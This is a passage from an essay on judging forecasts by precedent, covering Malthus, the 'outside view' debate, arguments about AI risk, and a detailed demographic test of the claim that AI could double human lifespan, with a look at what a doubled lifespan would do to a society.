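*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) makes part of his idea precise. It proves that the relation between an outcome and its direct causes stays the same across settings if the mechanism linking them does too. The proof doesn't help find the causes. Haavelmo thought that no formal method could, and that economists had to rely on intuition and factual knowledge. How long a relation has held is a poor substitute for that knowledge, because a fragile relation can last for centuries if nothing disturbs it.

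### Malthus

The relation between population and wages in England was one of these. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of the English in the fourteenth century. Labour became scarce, and real wages rose over the following century. When the population recovered in the sixteenth century, real wages fell.

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Thomas Malthus argued that wages could not stay high. Land was limited, so each additional worker added less food than the last. Higher wages let people marry earlier and raise more children, and the growing number of workers then pushed wages back down. He supposed that a population with plenty of food would double every 25 years, as it had in North America, while food production could at best grow by a fixed amount every 25 years.

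Over the next hundred years, the population of England and Wales rose from about 9 million to more than 32 million, and real wages rose as well. Production grew faster than the population. Then, from about the 1870s, couples began to have fewer children even though they were richer than their parents.

Malthus could have known that his argument depended on both of these causes. He had no measurements to support his limit on the growth of food, which was a supposition. He also knew that people could limit births, since he discussed late marriage at length. The Marquis de Condorcet, one of the writers he was answering, had predicted that the same land would yield more and that people would choose not to have children they could not make happy. Malthus took him to be hinting at contraception or promiscuity, and dismissed both as vice.

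Malthus could not have known how large the changes would be or when they would come. No country had yet sustained growth in output per person for a century. England had never held a census, and its birth rate was still rising when he wrote. But a careful reader in 1798 could have said that if farming improved quickly, or births stopped rising with wages, wages would end up higher than Malthus expected. That forecast has no date, but it is correct and relies only on what people knew at the time.

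### Four questions

These cases suggest four questions to ask of any precedent:

1. What produced the past outcome?
2. Which of those causes does the new technology alter?
3. Does the forecast lie inside the range of the past cases?
4. Does the difference push the result in a known direction?

| Question | Population and wages, from 1798 | Inflation and output, in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
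| What produced the past outcome? | Limited land, slow gains in farming, and births that rose with wages | Sellers' surprise when inflation differed from the 2 per cent they expected |
| What changes? | The growth of productivity, and later the number of children couples had | The inflation that sellers expect |
| Is the forecast inside the past range? | No, because production had never grown so fast for so long | Perhaps for one year of 6 per cent inflation, but not for 6 per cent that everybody expects |
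| Is the direction known? | Yes, wages end up above the forecast | Yes, output ends up below the forecast |

The inflation example shows why the question about range has to cover the causes as well as the outcome. Prices may well have risen by 6 per cent in some past year, so a forecaster who checked only the inflation figures would have thought past experience covered the new policy.

Some differences between a precedent and a new case make the precedent stronger evidence. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is now. But cold hinders life, so the Antarctic microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars than on Mars today. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a method that scores overall resemblance would wrongly treat them as better evidence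 for life on Mars today.

When a forecaster knows which way an altered cause will push the outcome, a precedent can still set a limit on the forecast even if it no longer predicts the outcome itself. Malthus's rule, for instance, would have given a floor for wages in a country where farming was improving. When the direction is unknown, the altered cause is a reason to widen the range of the forecast, but not to move it up or down.

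A precedent can also pass all four questions and still fail, as the ether did, because people were wrong about what had produced the past outcome.

### Whether precedents weaken as causes diverge

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky accepted past cases as sufficient evidence only when similar forces are at work in every case, including the new one. He expected forecasts from past cases to become steadily less accurate as the causal structure of the new case diverged from theirs, until weak predictions based on causes did better. Hanson was sceptical but said he would defer to more systematic data. Yudkowsky thought such data would be hard to collect fairly, because famous disputes tend to involve unusual breaks with the past, and anyone looking back can pick out the forecasters who happened to be right.

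The cases above support Yudkowsky's claim if "causal structure" means the causes of the particular outcome, but they don't support the looser idea that precedents are worth less whenever a change is large or strange. Galileo reasoned successfully from the Earth to the moon because the one cause he needed was the same in both places. In the inflation example, the country, firms and currency were the same as before, but the government's precedent failed because one expectation had changed. A precedent's value also need not decline steadily, since changing a single cause is enough if the outcome depended on it. Forecasters should therefore give a precedent less weight the more its outcome depended on the causes that changed.

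### The charge that claims of novelty cannot be refuted

Anyone who dislikes a base rate can use this advice to dismiss it, because there is always some difference to point to. *But AI is Different*, a 2026 blog post, criticizes arguments that AI could be catastrophic for doing this. The post gives three examples of an appeal to experience and the usual reply. People have controlled coerced populations for millennia, but a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. Humans and chimpanzees don't strictly pursue a single goal, but a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way to. AI progress depends on building more chips, but a system smarter than us would get around that limit. In each case, the post argues, the reply imagines a future system so powerful that the comparison no longer applies.

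The post calls this premise "self-sealing". Its defenders can say that superintelligence lies outside every sample, that enough intelligence removes any obstacle, and that an unspecified system differs from the past in whatever way their argument requires, so evidence from present systems can't count against it. According to the post, this is why well-informed people who share the same facts put the risk anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent, but it doesn't measure how much of the spread this explains.

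It adds that historians and economists still disagree about what ended slavery and how much the internet contributed to economic output. If people can't explain past events even with full archives, they should do even worse at predicting an unprecedented system by pure argument. In a comment, an AI agent calling itself Luci replied that this also undermines confidence that AI is relevantly like earlier cases. This is a good reply, because someone who uses a precedent has to know what caused the past outcome. If nobody knows why slavery ended, nobody knows whether the same causes are at work today.

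In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, an exchange on the extropy-chat mailing list, one participant proposed another way to test claims of novelty, which was to collect past predictions of events that the predictor said were unlike anything before and count how many came true. Another participant objected that a class made up for the purpose doesn't provide an outside view. The count would be useful for judging someone who says only that this time is different, but it would group Condorcet, who said which causes would change, with prophets who named no causes.

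A difference between past and present should count against a precedent only if the person claiming it can name the cause that has changed, the direction in which the change pushes the outcome, and an observation that would show the claim to be wrong. Condorcet's claim meets this standard. He named better farming and deliberate limits on births as the causes, and he predicted higher living standards. A century in which yields stagnated or richer couples kept having more children would have refuted him.

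By this standard, the replies in the post vary in quality. The one about control includes both a cause and a direction: greater capability makes control harder. It would lose support if the same methods of control kept working on increasingly capable systems. The reply that a smarter system would get around the shortage of chips fails because it includes no explanation of how. A better version would be that AI can do the work of human researchers, and that the number of researchers has limited progress more than the supply of chips has. That version would be wrong if AI systems did most of the research and progress was no faster.

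Some claims about superintelligence may be impossible to test before it arrives. A forecaster can allow for the possibility that they are true by widening the range of outcomes, but they give no reason to prefer one outcome within it. People who say that AI will follow the usual pattern have to meet the same standard, by naming the causes they expect to persist and saying what would show that those causes had changed. Malthus did most of this, setting out his causes so clearly that later readers could see which of them had failed.

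## Taking a precedent apart: whether lifespan can double again

Demographers can reconstruct much of why life expectancy rose, even though nobody set out the causes in advance, as Malthus did for wages. They use death records, which in Sweden go back to the 1750s, to see at which ages deaths became rarer and therefore how much more can be gained at each age.

### Amodei's argument

Amodei claims that human scientists working without AI would double the lifespan over the twenty-first century, and that AI would compress that century of biology into five to ten years. He stated this more explicitly as a conditional at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, he said that a doubling is "not at all crazy" for anyone who believes it would otherwise take 100 years. The history of life expectancy is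 relevant only to the first claim, because the second depends on his separate estimate of what limits progress in biology.

Besides the rise in lifespan from about 40 years to about 75, Amodei cites drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent with limited ill effects, and turtles that live 200 years. He concludes that people are not at some theoretical upper limit. He guesses that researchers most need reliable biomarkers of ageing, measurements that show how fast someone is ageing without waiting for them to die. These would have to stay accurate once researchers began choosing drugs by them, since a drug might improve the measurement without slowing ageing. He adds that at a lifespan of 150, people might reach "escape velocity", where treatments improve fast enough to keep them alive until better ones arrive. Aubrey de Grey discussed the prospect in *Escape Velocity*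 (2004). Amodei says there is no guarantee that it is biologically possible.

In a footnote, he defends the trend as a sum of unlike parts and adds, "I think human science would probably find a way to continue this trend". His precedent is therefore a claim about research, that scientists have kept finding ways to lengthen life and so will probably find the next one, whatever it turns out to be.

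### How fast the trend was

Whether a life expectancy of 150 is "on trend" depends on how the forecaster measures the trend. A rise from 40 to 75 is nearly a doubling, and another doubling gives 150. It is also a gain of 35 years, and another 35 gives 110. A forecaster with only those two figures can't tell whether to project another doubling or another 35-year gain.

Data from a longer period support counting gains in years rather than doublings. In *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel plotted the highest female life expectancy in any country for each year since 1840. This record rose almost linearly, by 0.243 years per calendar year, from a little over 45 years in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan. It took 160 years to nearly double. If the trend continued, the record would reach about 109 after another century and 150 around 2270.

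Life expectancy rose faster in populations that started far behind the leaders because they could copy what the leaders had done, but the leaders have no one ahead of them to copy. Even in the United States, life expectancy did not double in the twentieth century. *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011* gives 49.2 years in 1900 and 77.9 in 2007, a rise of 58 per cent. Leaving causes aside, the trend among the longest-lived populations is a gain of about 24 years per century, a third of the 75 that Amodei needs.

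### Where the added years came from

Most of the early rise in life expectancy came from preventing deaths among the young, which were the easiest to prevent, and each child saved gained decades of life. Economics from the Top Down compares countries since 1950. About a fifth of infants die before their first birthday where life expectancy is below 30, and the share is more than 100 times smaller where it is above 80. Over the same range, the risk of death at age 99 falls by only about half.

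Gains from falling child mortality run out, because the rate can't fall below zero. By the early 2000s, so few Americans died young that preventing every death before age 50 would have added only about 3.5 years to life expectancy.

*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) measures how much this matters for people now alive. It covers 23 rich countries and follows cohorts, meaning everyone born in a given year, instead of combining the death rates of a single calendar year. In the leading countries, each successive cohort born between 1900 and 1938 lived 0.46 years longer than the one before. For people born between 1939 and 2000, many of whom are still alive, six forecasting methods all gave smaller gains, between 0.22 and 0.29 years per cohort. At the old pace, people born in 1980 would have had a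 life expectancy of 100, but under these forecasts no cohort born up to 2000 reaches that level.

They then broke down the gains by age for Switzerland, which often leads the rankings. The right-hand column shows the results if future death rates fall twice as fast as they forecast.

| Ages at which mortality fell | Years gained per cohort, born 1900–1938 | Born 1939–2000, forecast | Born 1939–2000, with progress doubled |
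|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 5 to 20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 20 to 40 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Over 60 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| All ages | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Mortality among children under 5 accounts for 54 per cent of the slowdown, and mortality among everyone under 20 accounts for 70 per cent. These contributions are observed rather than forecast, because even the youngest people in the study had already turned 20. If future progress were twice as fast as forecast, gains among the over-60s would be nearly double those of the past, but the total gain would still be far below its earlier level.

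The forecasting methods may underestimate how long people will live. Andrade and colleagues tested five of them on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose survival they could check, and some predicted shorter lives than people had. For the leading countries, the average error ranged from 13 to 79 per cent of the gap between the new forecasts and the old trend, depending on the method. Under the worst method, bias could explain much of the forecast slowdown, but not the part that comes from smaller gains in survival among children. Andrade and colleagues do not take their result as evidence for or against a biological limit, and they acknowledge that a medical breakthrough could overturn the result.

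Curing the diseases of old age would raise life expectancy more than preventing the remaining deaths among the young, but less than one might expect. If diabetes, heart and artery disease and every form of cancer had disappeared around 2000, American life expectancy would have risen from 78 to about 90. The gain is limited because people who escape one disease of old age soon face the others. Amodei's essay also predicts the end of most cancer and much better treatment of heart disease, but both could happen and still leave lifespans far short of 150.

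### What the arithmetic of ageing requires

Among adults, the yearly risk of death rises by nearly the same percentage with each year of age. The actuary Benjamin Gompertz described this pattern in 1825, and demographers write it as

yearly risk of death at age x = a·exp(bx)

Here a sets the general level of risk and b is the rate of ageing. With b at 0.095, a typical value for rich countries, the risk grows by about a tenth each year and doubles every 7.3 years.

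The most common age at death is the age at which the yearly risk reaches b, here 9.5 per cent. Deaths rise each year until then because the risk grows faster than the number of survivors shrinks, and they fall once the survivors shrink faster. If the most common age at death is 85, a is about 0.00003.

Medicine can lengthen life in this model by lowering a or b. Halving a halves the risk at every adult age, so everyone reaches each level of risk 7.3 years later, and the most common age at death moves from 85 to 92. Each further halving adds another 7.3 years. To add 75 years, medicine would have to divide the risk by exp(0.095 × 75), or about 1,240, which would give an 85-year-old the risk that the formula now gives for a ten-year-old.

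Halving b has a far larger effect. With a unchanged and b at 0.0475, the most common age at death is

ln(0.0475 / 0.00003) / 0.0475 ≈ 155

| Change | Most common age at death |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| Half the risk at every adult age | 92 |
| A tenth of the risk at every adult age | 109 |
| 1/1,240 of the risk at every adult age | 160 |
| Half the rate of ageing, from the start of life | 155 |
| Half the rate of ageing, from age 30 | 125 |
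| Half the rate of ageing, from age 50 | 105 |

The age at which treatment starts matters a lot because slowing the rise in risk does not reverse the rise that has already happened. Even with a drug that halved the rate of ageing, a 50-year-old would live to only about 105. For people already in middle age to reach 150, medicine would have to undo ageing as well as slow it.

Past progress lowered a. In *Biodemography of human ageing* (2010), Vaupel reviewed the evidence and concluded that deterioration starts later than it used to but then proceeds just as fast. People now have at 80 the death rates they once had at 70, and at 90 those they once had at 80. The decline that used to take ten years still takes ten years, whereas it might take fifteen if ageing had slowed. In the formula, a ten-year delay corresponds to a cut of about 60 per cent in a. Over much of the twentieth century b increased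 slightly, making risk rise more steeply with age, and it has been roughly constant since.

Vaupel was the best-known optimist about longer lives, so his agreement on this point carries weight. He thought that most children born since 2000 in long-lived countries would reach 100 if progress continued at its historical pace, and he expected this to happen through further delay. He and his opponents disagreed about how far delay could go, but neither side claimed that anyone had slowed human ageing.

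The formula fails among the very oldest. Pearce and Raftery (2021), in *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections*, examined records of 1,119 people who died at 110 or older. Their yearly risk of death stayed near 50 per cent rather than climbing further. As more people reach 110, some will break records. Pearce and Raftery estimate an 89 per cent chance that somebody will live to at least 126 by 2100, and a 13 per cent chance that somebody will live to at least 130. But at a yearly risk of 50 per cent, a person aged 110 has only about one chance in a trillion of reaching 150.

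### Ceilings that people kept passing

Most experts who announced a limit to life expectancy were soon proved wrong. In 1928, when American life expectancy was about 57, the statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate each age group could reach and calculated a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years. He had no data for New Zealand, where life expectancy among non-Maori women had already reached 65.93 in 1921. Oeppen and Vaupel collected such limits published from 1928 to 1990 and found that populations passed them, on average, five years after publication.

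One of those ceilings came from S. Jay Olshansky, who studies public health at the University of Illinois at Chicago. In 1990 he and his colleagues wrote that a 50-year-old should not expect to live more than another 35 years unless somebody learned to control the rate of ageing. Japanese women passed that mark in 1996 without any such discovery.

These failures count in Amodei's favour. Dublin reasoned carefully from the medicine he knew and explicitly assumed no "radical innovations". His method could not include treatments that nobody had yet invented. Someone who explains today why life expectancy can't rise much further may be making the same mistake.

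The trend also continued when the source of the gains changed. Before 1950 most of the gains came from fewer deaths among the young, and afterwards survival past 65 mattered more. A Japanese woman of 65 could expect another 13 years in 1950 and another 22 by about 2000, while her chance of living to 100 rose from less than one in 1,000 to one in 20. In the 1960s many people thought progress was over because rich countries had nearly eliminated the deadly infections. Then deaths from heart and artery disease began to fall, in what demographers call the cardiovascular revolution. This is the best case for Amodei's footnote, since researchers found a new way to lengthen life just after an old one had run out.

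*Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, a reply to Oeppen and Vaupel from the French demographic institute INED, argues, however, that the pace of progress has varied with its causes. Life expectancy kept rising when the main cause shifted from the fight against infectious disease to the cardiovascular revolution, but it rose more slowly. On this reading, Oeppen and Vaupel fitted one straight line to several periods with different slopes.

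The best recent evidence that progress in longevity continues comes from *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026), which covers 450 regions in 13 Western European countries from 1992 to 2019. Progress slowed sharply on average, but much less in the 10% of regions where people lived longest.

| Days of life expectancy gained per year | 1990s | 2010s |
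|---|---|---|
| Men, longest-lived regions | 90 | 77 |
| Men, shortest-lived regions | 129 | 59 |
| Women, longest-lived regions | 60 | 44 |
| Women, shortest-lived regions | 94 | 39 |

Bonnet and colleagues see the steadiness at the top as a sign that life expectancy has not reached its limit. They attribute most of the slowdown elsewhere to ages 55 to 74. Among women of those ages, the chance of dying fell 2.1 per cent a year in the 1990s but only 0.7 per cent a year in the 2010s. Smoking, diet and alcohol, which people can change, probably contributed. The slowdown that Andrade and colleagues found has a different cause, because they compared people born while child deaths were falling fast with people born after most of that gain had been made. A country could reverse the European slowdown by improving the health of people in their sixties, but it can't repeat the fall in child deaths.

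The steady gains among the leading regions also partly reflect changes in which regions lead. Those that led in the early 1990s have since slowed, and others have replaced them. Male life expectancy in the western part of inner London ranked 132nd in 2005 and first in 2019. If healthy, well-paid people moved there, some of that rise is due to a change of residents. Even at the leaders' pace, life expectancy would not come close to doubling in a century. Gains of 77 days a year would add 21 years for men, and gains of 44 days a year would add 12 years for women.

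Olshansky returned to the question in 2024. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that he and his colleagues examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and eight of the longest-lived countries. Gains slowed in almost all of them. Even in Hong Kong, where people live longest, only 12.8 per cent of girls and 4.4 per cent of boys born in 2019 would reach 100 at current death rates. The team also calculated that if life expectancy kept rising rapidly, about 6 per cent of Japanese women would live to 150. Olshansky hoped readers would find this ridiculous, but that is a weak argument, because a Japanese woman's present chance of reaching 100 would have looked absurd in 1950.

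His paper's main conclusion is that radical life extension is implausible this century "unless the process of biological aging can be slowed". Amodei expects that it can be, so the paper does not contradict him. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing at Harvard, accepted the finding but pointed out that nobody had put a strategy for slowing ageing into practice during those thirty years. Data from the period therefore can't show whether such a strategy would work.

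### Attempts to slow ageing

Experiments on laboratory animals provide evidence missing from death records. Silencing one gene in the insulin pathway nearly doubles a worm's life, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025). The essay also describes two newer methods that have lengthened animals' lives. One removes senescent cells, which have stopped working properly and inflame neighbouring cells. The other, epigenetic reprogramming, uses the technology behind cloning and has extended the remaining lives of old animals.

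The gains are smaller in mammals. Mice and rats on about 60 per cent of their normal food often live more than 30 per cent longer, and in some experiments 50 per cent. By 2003 the largest increase achieved in a mammal was about 75 per cent, in mice with both a mutation and a restricted diet. Dogs on restricted diets gained 16 per cent. Mair's account of why hunger lengthens life suggests that people might gain less than mice. When food is scarce, some animals put off reproduction and maintain their bodies until the famine ends. A famine of one season takes up a much larger part of a mouse's life than of a person's, so people may have evolved a weaker version of this response.

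Even if the rat results applied fully to humans, they would not double the human lifespan. An increase of 25 to 50 per cent would raise a typical age at death from 85 to between 106 and 128. A longer maximum lifespan doesn't show that the rate of ageing fell, since a lower risk of death at every age would lengthen the longest lives too. To distinguish the two, researchers have to compare how steeply the risk of death rises with age in treated and untreated animals.

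*Natural killer cell-based senotherapy* (2026), a review of a proposed treatment that uses immune cells, names turtles and naked mole-rats as animals with "negligible senescence", meaning that their risk of death doesn't rise with age in the usual way. These animals show that ageing at the human rate is not a law of biology, but not that a drug can give an adult human the biology of a turtle. That biology evolved over millions of years and affects the whole body from the start of life.

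Human genetics has offered no obvious target either. Vaupel reported that genes explain only about a quarter of the variation in how long adults live. The best-established variants, in the APOE gene, change the risk of death at older ages by a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.2. In the Gompertz formula, a factor of 1.2 corresponds to about two years. Vaupel expected that hundreds or thousands of genes each have a small effect, and that variants which greatly lengthen life are rare because they reduce reproduction.

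There is still little evidence from people. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, argued that there is no fixed limit, since diet, genetic changes and the drug rapamycin all extend maximum lifespan in animals. He also wrote that nobody was yet using such treatments against human ageing. In October 2024 Mair said that researchers had begun trials of restricted eating and intermittent fasting but had no definitive data, and that it was too soon to know whether eating less slows ageing in people. The immune-cell review, published in January 2026, still relied on evidence from laboratory animals to argue that maximum human lifespan might be malleable.

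A trial that followed people to the end of their lives would take decades, which is why Amodei wants biomarkers. He admits that scientists might double the lifespan within his five to ten years and not know it. But a shorter trial could still provide some evidence. If a drug halved the rate of ageing in people of 70, the Gompertz formula implies that about 25 in 100 of those who took it would die within ten years, compared with 32 in 100 untreated people. A trial with a few thousand volunteers could detect that difference. To distinguish slower ageing from an ordinary reduction in risk, researchers would check whether the proportional gap in death rates kept widening. If the gap appeared at once and then stayed in proportion, the drug would have lowered a and left b unchanged.

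### What the precedent supports

Amodei's footnote is right that causes as different as vaccines and heart medicine added up to a steady rise in lifespan, and that people who declared the rise finished were usually wrong. But these causes all lowered the risk of death at some ages, and none slowed the increase in that risk with age. The rate of ageing, the basic parameter here, stayed fixed throughout, so we can't infer from the trend how hard it is to change.

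Mair's point is also a reason not to treat the trend as a record of failure, because the rate of ageing stayed flat in the data when no country was trying to slow it. The record gives good reason to expect researchers to find more ways to prevent deaths, but almost no reason to expect either success or failure at slowing ageing.

If AI compressed a century of medical progress into a decade, the straight line that Oeppen and Vaupel fitted would add about 24 years, and the recent pace of Europe's leading regions would add 12 to 21. Life expectancy in the longest-lived countries would be roughly 100 to 110. That would be an enormous change, and the precedent supports it if the claim about AI's speed is right. The other 40 or 50 years needed to double lifespan depend on lowering the rate of ageing or reversing damage already done. A forecaster has to judge that part from the biology, and the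 most useful new evidence would be a treatment that flattens the rise in death risk with age in a long-lived mammal.

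## Forecasting from causes: what a doubled lifespan would do to a society

Suppose researchers learn to slow ageing, and people live to 160 instead of 80. No society has ever contained such people, so a forecaster has few past cases to use. Some consequences are still easy to calculate. For instance, if people live twice as long and the number of births each year stays the same, the population will eventually double.

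A first-principles forecast of this kind has four steps. The forecaster first lists what depends directly on lifespan, such as population size, career length and the age at which people inherit. Next come the accounting identities, equations that hold by definition whatever people do. The forecaster then adds guesses about how people would respond, for example by having children later. Finally, the forecaster repeats the calculation under different guesses and marks the results that hold under all of them.

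The forecast starts with accounting identities, which hold however people behave, and then turns to behavioural responses. Predictions of those responses are open to the Lucas critique because they rely on past behaviour, and people who expect to live to 160 may not behave like anyone on record.

A forecaster also has to decide what a doubled life would look like. *Beyond Therapy*, a 2003 report to George W. Bush from the President's Council on Bioethics, described three possibilities. Every stage of life, including childhood, might lengthen in proportion. The healthy middle years might lengthen while growing up and declining took as long as they do now. Or people might stay healthy for a very long time and then die quickly.

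The calculations below use the second pattern, in which people start work at 25, have children at about 30 and stay fit until late in life. For simplicity, everyone takes the treatment and it works fully at any age, although in reality slowing ageing in a 50-year-old would add far fewer years.

### Population

If births and death rates stay the same for long enough, a country without migration reaches a steady state in which

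population = yearly births × life expectancy at birth

A country with 100,000 births a year has 8 million people if they live to 80 and 16 million if they live to 160. The increase takes 80 years, during which births continue at the same rate and almost nobody dies of old age.

A steady state requires women to have about 2.1 children each, and in most rich countries they have fewer. If they have 1.5, each generation is five-sevenths the size of the one before. Yearly births fall from 100,000 to about 71,000 for the next 30 years, then to 51,000, then to 36,000.

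| Population in millions | At the start | After 80 years | After 160 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People live to 80, 2.1 children per woman | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| People live to 160, 2.1 children per woman | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| People live to 80, 1.5 children per woman | 8 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| People live to 160, 1.5 children per woman | 8 | 12.4 | 6.2 |

With 1.5 children per woman, the longer-lived country grows for 80 years, then shrinks, and is back to its starting size after about 140. It can't grow without limit because its future births form a shrinking series. The country used to have 3 million births in 30 years, so all the births still to come add up to

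3 million × (5/7 + 25/49 + 125/343 + …) = 7.5 million

Even if nobody ever died again, the population would never exceed 15.5 million.

Longer lives raise the size of a population without changing its long-run growth rate, as More points out in *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*. This holds as long as people have the same number of children at the same ages. But the difference in size can be large. After 80 years, the longer-lived country with 1.5 children per woman has nearly three times as many people as the shorter-lived one.

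In *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging*, Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2010) projected Sweden's population a century ahead, starting from 9.1 million people in 2005 and holding fertility at that year's level. In one scenario, nobody aged after 60, so the risk of death stopped rising at that age. According to More, this raised the median lifespan from 84 to 134 years for men and from 88 to 180 for women. The population grew to only 11.0 million over the century.

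| Scenario for Sweden | Change in population after 100 years |
|---|---|
| No treatment | Falls by a third |
| 10% of people stop ageing at 60 | Falls by 28% |
| 10% at first, then another 1% each year, with 5% never accepting treatment | Falls by 13.5% |
| Everyone stops ageing at 60 | Rises by 22% |
| Everyone grows biologically younger from 40, until their risk of death is that of a ten-year-old | Rises by 47% |

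In *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova*, the two demographers attribute the slow growth to Sweden's low fertility. When women have fewer than two children on average, the population approaches a ceiling. They add that there is no single forecast, because it depends on future fertility.

The 22 per cent figure, which advocates of longer lives quote to show that fears of overpopulation are needless, looks small partly because the population would shrink without treatment. The projected 11 million Swedes are about 80 per cent more than the 6 million there would otherwise be. The projections are better as a comparison of death rates than as a forecast for Sweden, whose population passed 10 million in 2017, largely because of immigration.

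Fixed fertility is the assumption most likely to fail. A treatment that slowed ageing might also delay menopause, and women with 50 fertile years might have more children than women with 30. An average of 2.2 children per woman would remove the ceiling. But according to the President's Council on Bioethics, most methods that slow ageing in laboratory animals also make them less fertile. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger in people.

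A change in death rates can alter a population faster than a change in births. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* compares how lower death rates and higher fertility would affect countries' populations by 2050. Bulgaria had 6.9 million people in 2021, and the United Nations expects 5.5 million in 2050. With Japan's death rates it would have 6.3 million, whereas an immediate rise in fertility to replacement level would give it 5.9 million. Lower death rates would also do more than higher fertility in at least 27 other countries and territories. In China, where fertility is very low, higher fertility would do more.

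Few people have modelled the wider effects of ending ageing. Fight Aging!'s *A Demographic Model of a World with Negligible Senescence* (2015) describes one attempt, which covers energy use and retirement as well as population. The blog campaigns for treatments to end ageing, and the post suggests that the model may overstate some of the problems.

### Work, pensions, inheritance and opinion

In an organisation with a fixed number of posts, lengthening careers from 40 years to 100 would cut the share of posts vacated by retirement each year from 2.5 per cent to 1 per cent. A university with 1,000 tenured professors would replace 10 a year instead of 25. A court of nine judges would have a vacancy every nine years instead of every three if each judge served 81 years rather than 27.

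The President's Council on Bioethics feared that "a glut of the able" would leave the young waiting behind layers of healthy elders. That is likely where the number of posts is fixed, but less certain for the economy as a whole. If careers lengthen from 40 years to 100 in a society with 100,000 births a year, about 100,000 people still start work each year, but the workforce grows from 4 million to 10 million, so newcomers become a smaller share of it. Whether they find jobs depends on whether the economy creates 6 million more, which these figures don't rule out.

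If the most senior tenth of workers hold the top posts, people now reach them after 36 years of a 40-year career, but with 100-year careers they would wait 90. That wait depends on promotion by seniority, and employers could avoid it by promoting on merit or limiting terms of office.

The transition would be harder than the steady state. If everybody in work stays on for another 60 years, an organisation with a fixed number of posts can hire only when somebody resigns or dies early. The economy has to add 100,000 jobs every year, which means employment growth of 2.5 per cent in the first year and 2 per cent a year after a decade. The American labour force grew at about that rate in the 1970s, as the baby boomers and many more women took jobs. That is a usable precedent for the rate of growth, though not for a workforce in which nobody retires.

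For pensions that current workers pay for, the identity is

contribution rate = (pension ÷ wage) × (retired people ÷ workers)

Suppose the average pension is half the average wage and every age group is the same size.

| | Years at work | Years retired | Share of wages needed for pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live to 80, retire at 65 | 40 | 15 | 19% |
| Live to 160, retire at 65 | 40 | 95 | 119% |
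| Live to 160, retire at 125 | 100 | 35 | 17.5% |

Workers can't pay 119 per cent of their wages, so retirement at 65 on these terms would have to end. This holds however people respond, unless something other than wages pays for the pensions. Low fertility would make the problem worse by leaving fewer workers for each retired person.

Even small errors in forecasting lifespan are expensive. Olshansky, Goldman and colleagues warn that slight differences in forecasts of life expectancy produce very large differences in the number of people expected to reach old age. According to a calculation cited by More, delaying ageing enough to add 2.2 years of life would be worth $7.1 trillion to the United States over 50 years. The delay would also raise spending on public benefits unless the government raised the eligibility ages.

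People would inherit much later in life. A child born when the parents are 30 inherits at 50 if they die at 80, and at 130 if they die at 160. Estates would eventually pass down a family every 30 years, as they did before, but only after 80 years in which hardly anyone inherits. A family could also have six generations alive at once. The President's Council on Bioethics calculated that a child in a world of 150-year lifespans might have 64 living great-great-great-great-grandparents, and few siblings or cousins.

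It is harder to say whether wealth would become more concentrated. A fortune that earns 3 per cent a year above inflation grows more than tenfold in 80 extra years, which suggests that the very old would own most of the wealth. But returns might fall if everybody saved for longer, and parents might give money to their children while still alive. Governments could also tax wealth instead of waiting to tax estates.

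Predicting how quickly public opinion would change is the clearest example of a forecast that depends heavily on one guess, in this case whether adults change their views. Suppose people settle their views at 20 and never change them, and every new adult holds the same new view. That view will have majority support after 30 years if people live to 80, and after 70 years if they live to 160. The President's Council on Bioethics assumed something close to this when it wrote that few people can change their fundamental outlook once they reach intellectual maturity.

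People do change their minds on some questions. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 70 per cent in 2021. Generational replacement alone could barely have produced this rise, even if every new adult had been in favour and everyone who died had been opposed. Longer lives would slow change in beliefs that people rarely revise, but might have little effect on other beliefs.

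### What followed the first doubling

The obvious precedent for a doubled lifespan is the near-doubling of life expectancy since 1840. Most of the early gain came from fewer deaths among the young, so a forecaster has to separate the effects of more children surviving from those of adults living longer.

Births fell as life expectancy rose. In the United States, the birth rate dropped from just over 30 per 1,000 people in 1900 to about 15 in 2001. Critics once warned that saving children from malaria would cause overpopulation, but birth rates fell even faster than deaths. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* uses these declines as a precedent to infer that longer lifespans will probably reduce the burden of population too.

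Past declines in birth rates don't show that doubling the lifespan would lower them further, because those declines had other causes. The President's Council on Bioethics discussed slowing ageing at a March 2003 session on *Beyond Therapy* (2003). In the transcript, the law professor Rebecca Dresser gives the usual explanation for the decline, which is that when most children survive, parents no longer have ten in the hope of keeping two. She also cites contraception, prosperity and the changing roles of women. None of these causes would become stronger if people lived to 160 instead of 80. Leon Kass, who chaired the council, suspected that long-lived people also become less interested in raising successors. Michael Sandel, a political philosopher, replied that he couldn't see why he would want fewer children if he expected to live to 150.

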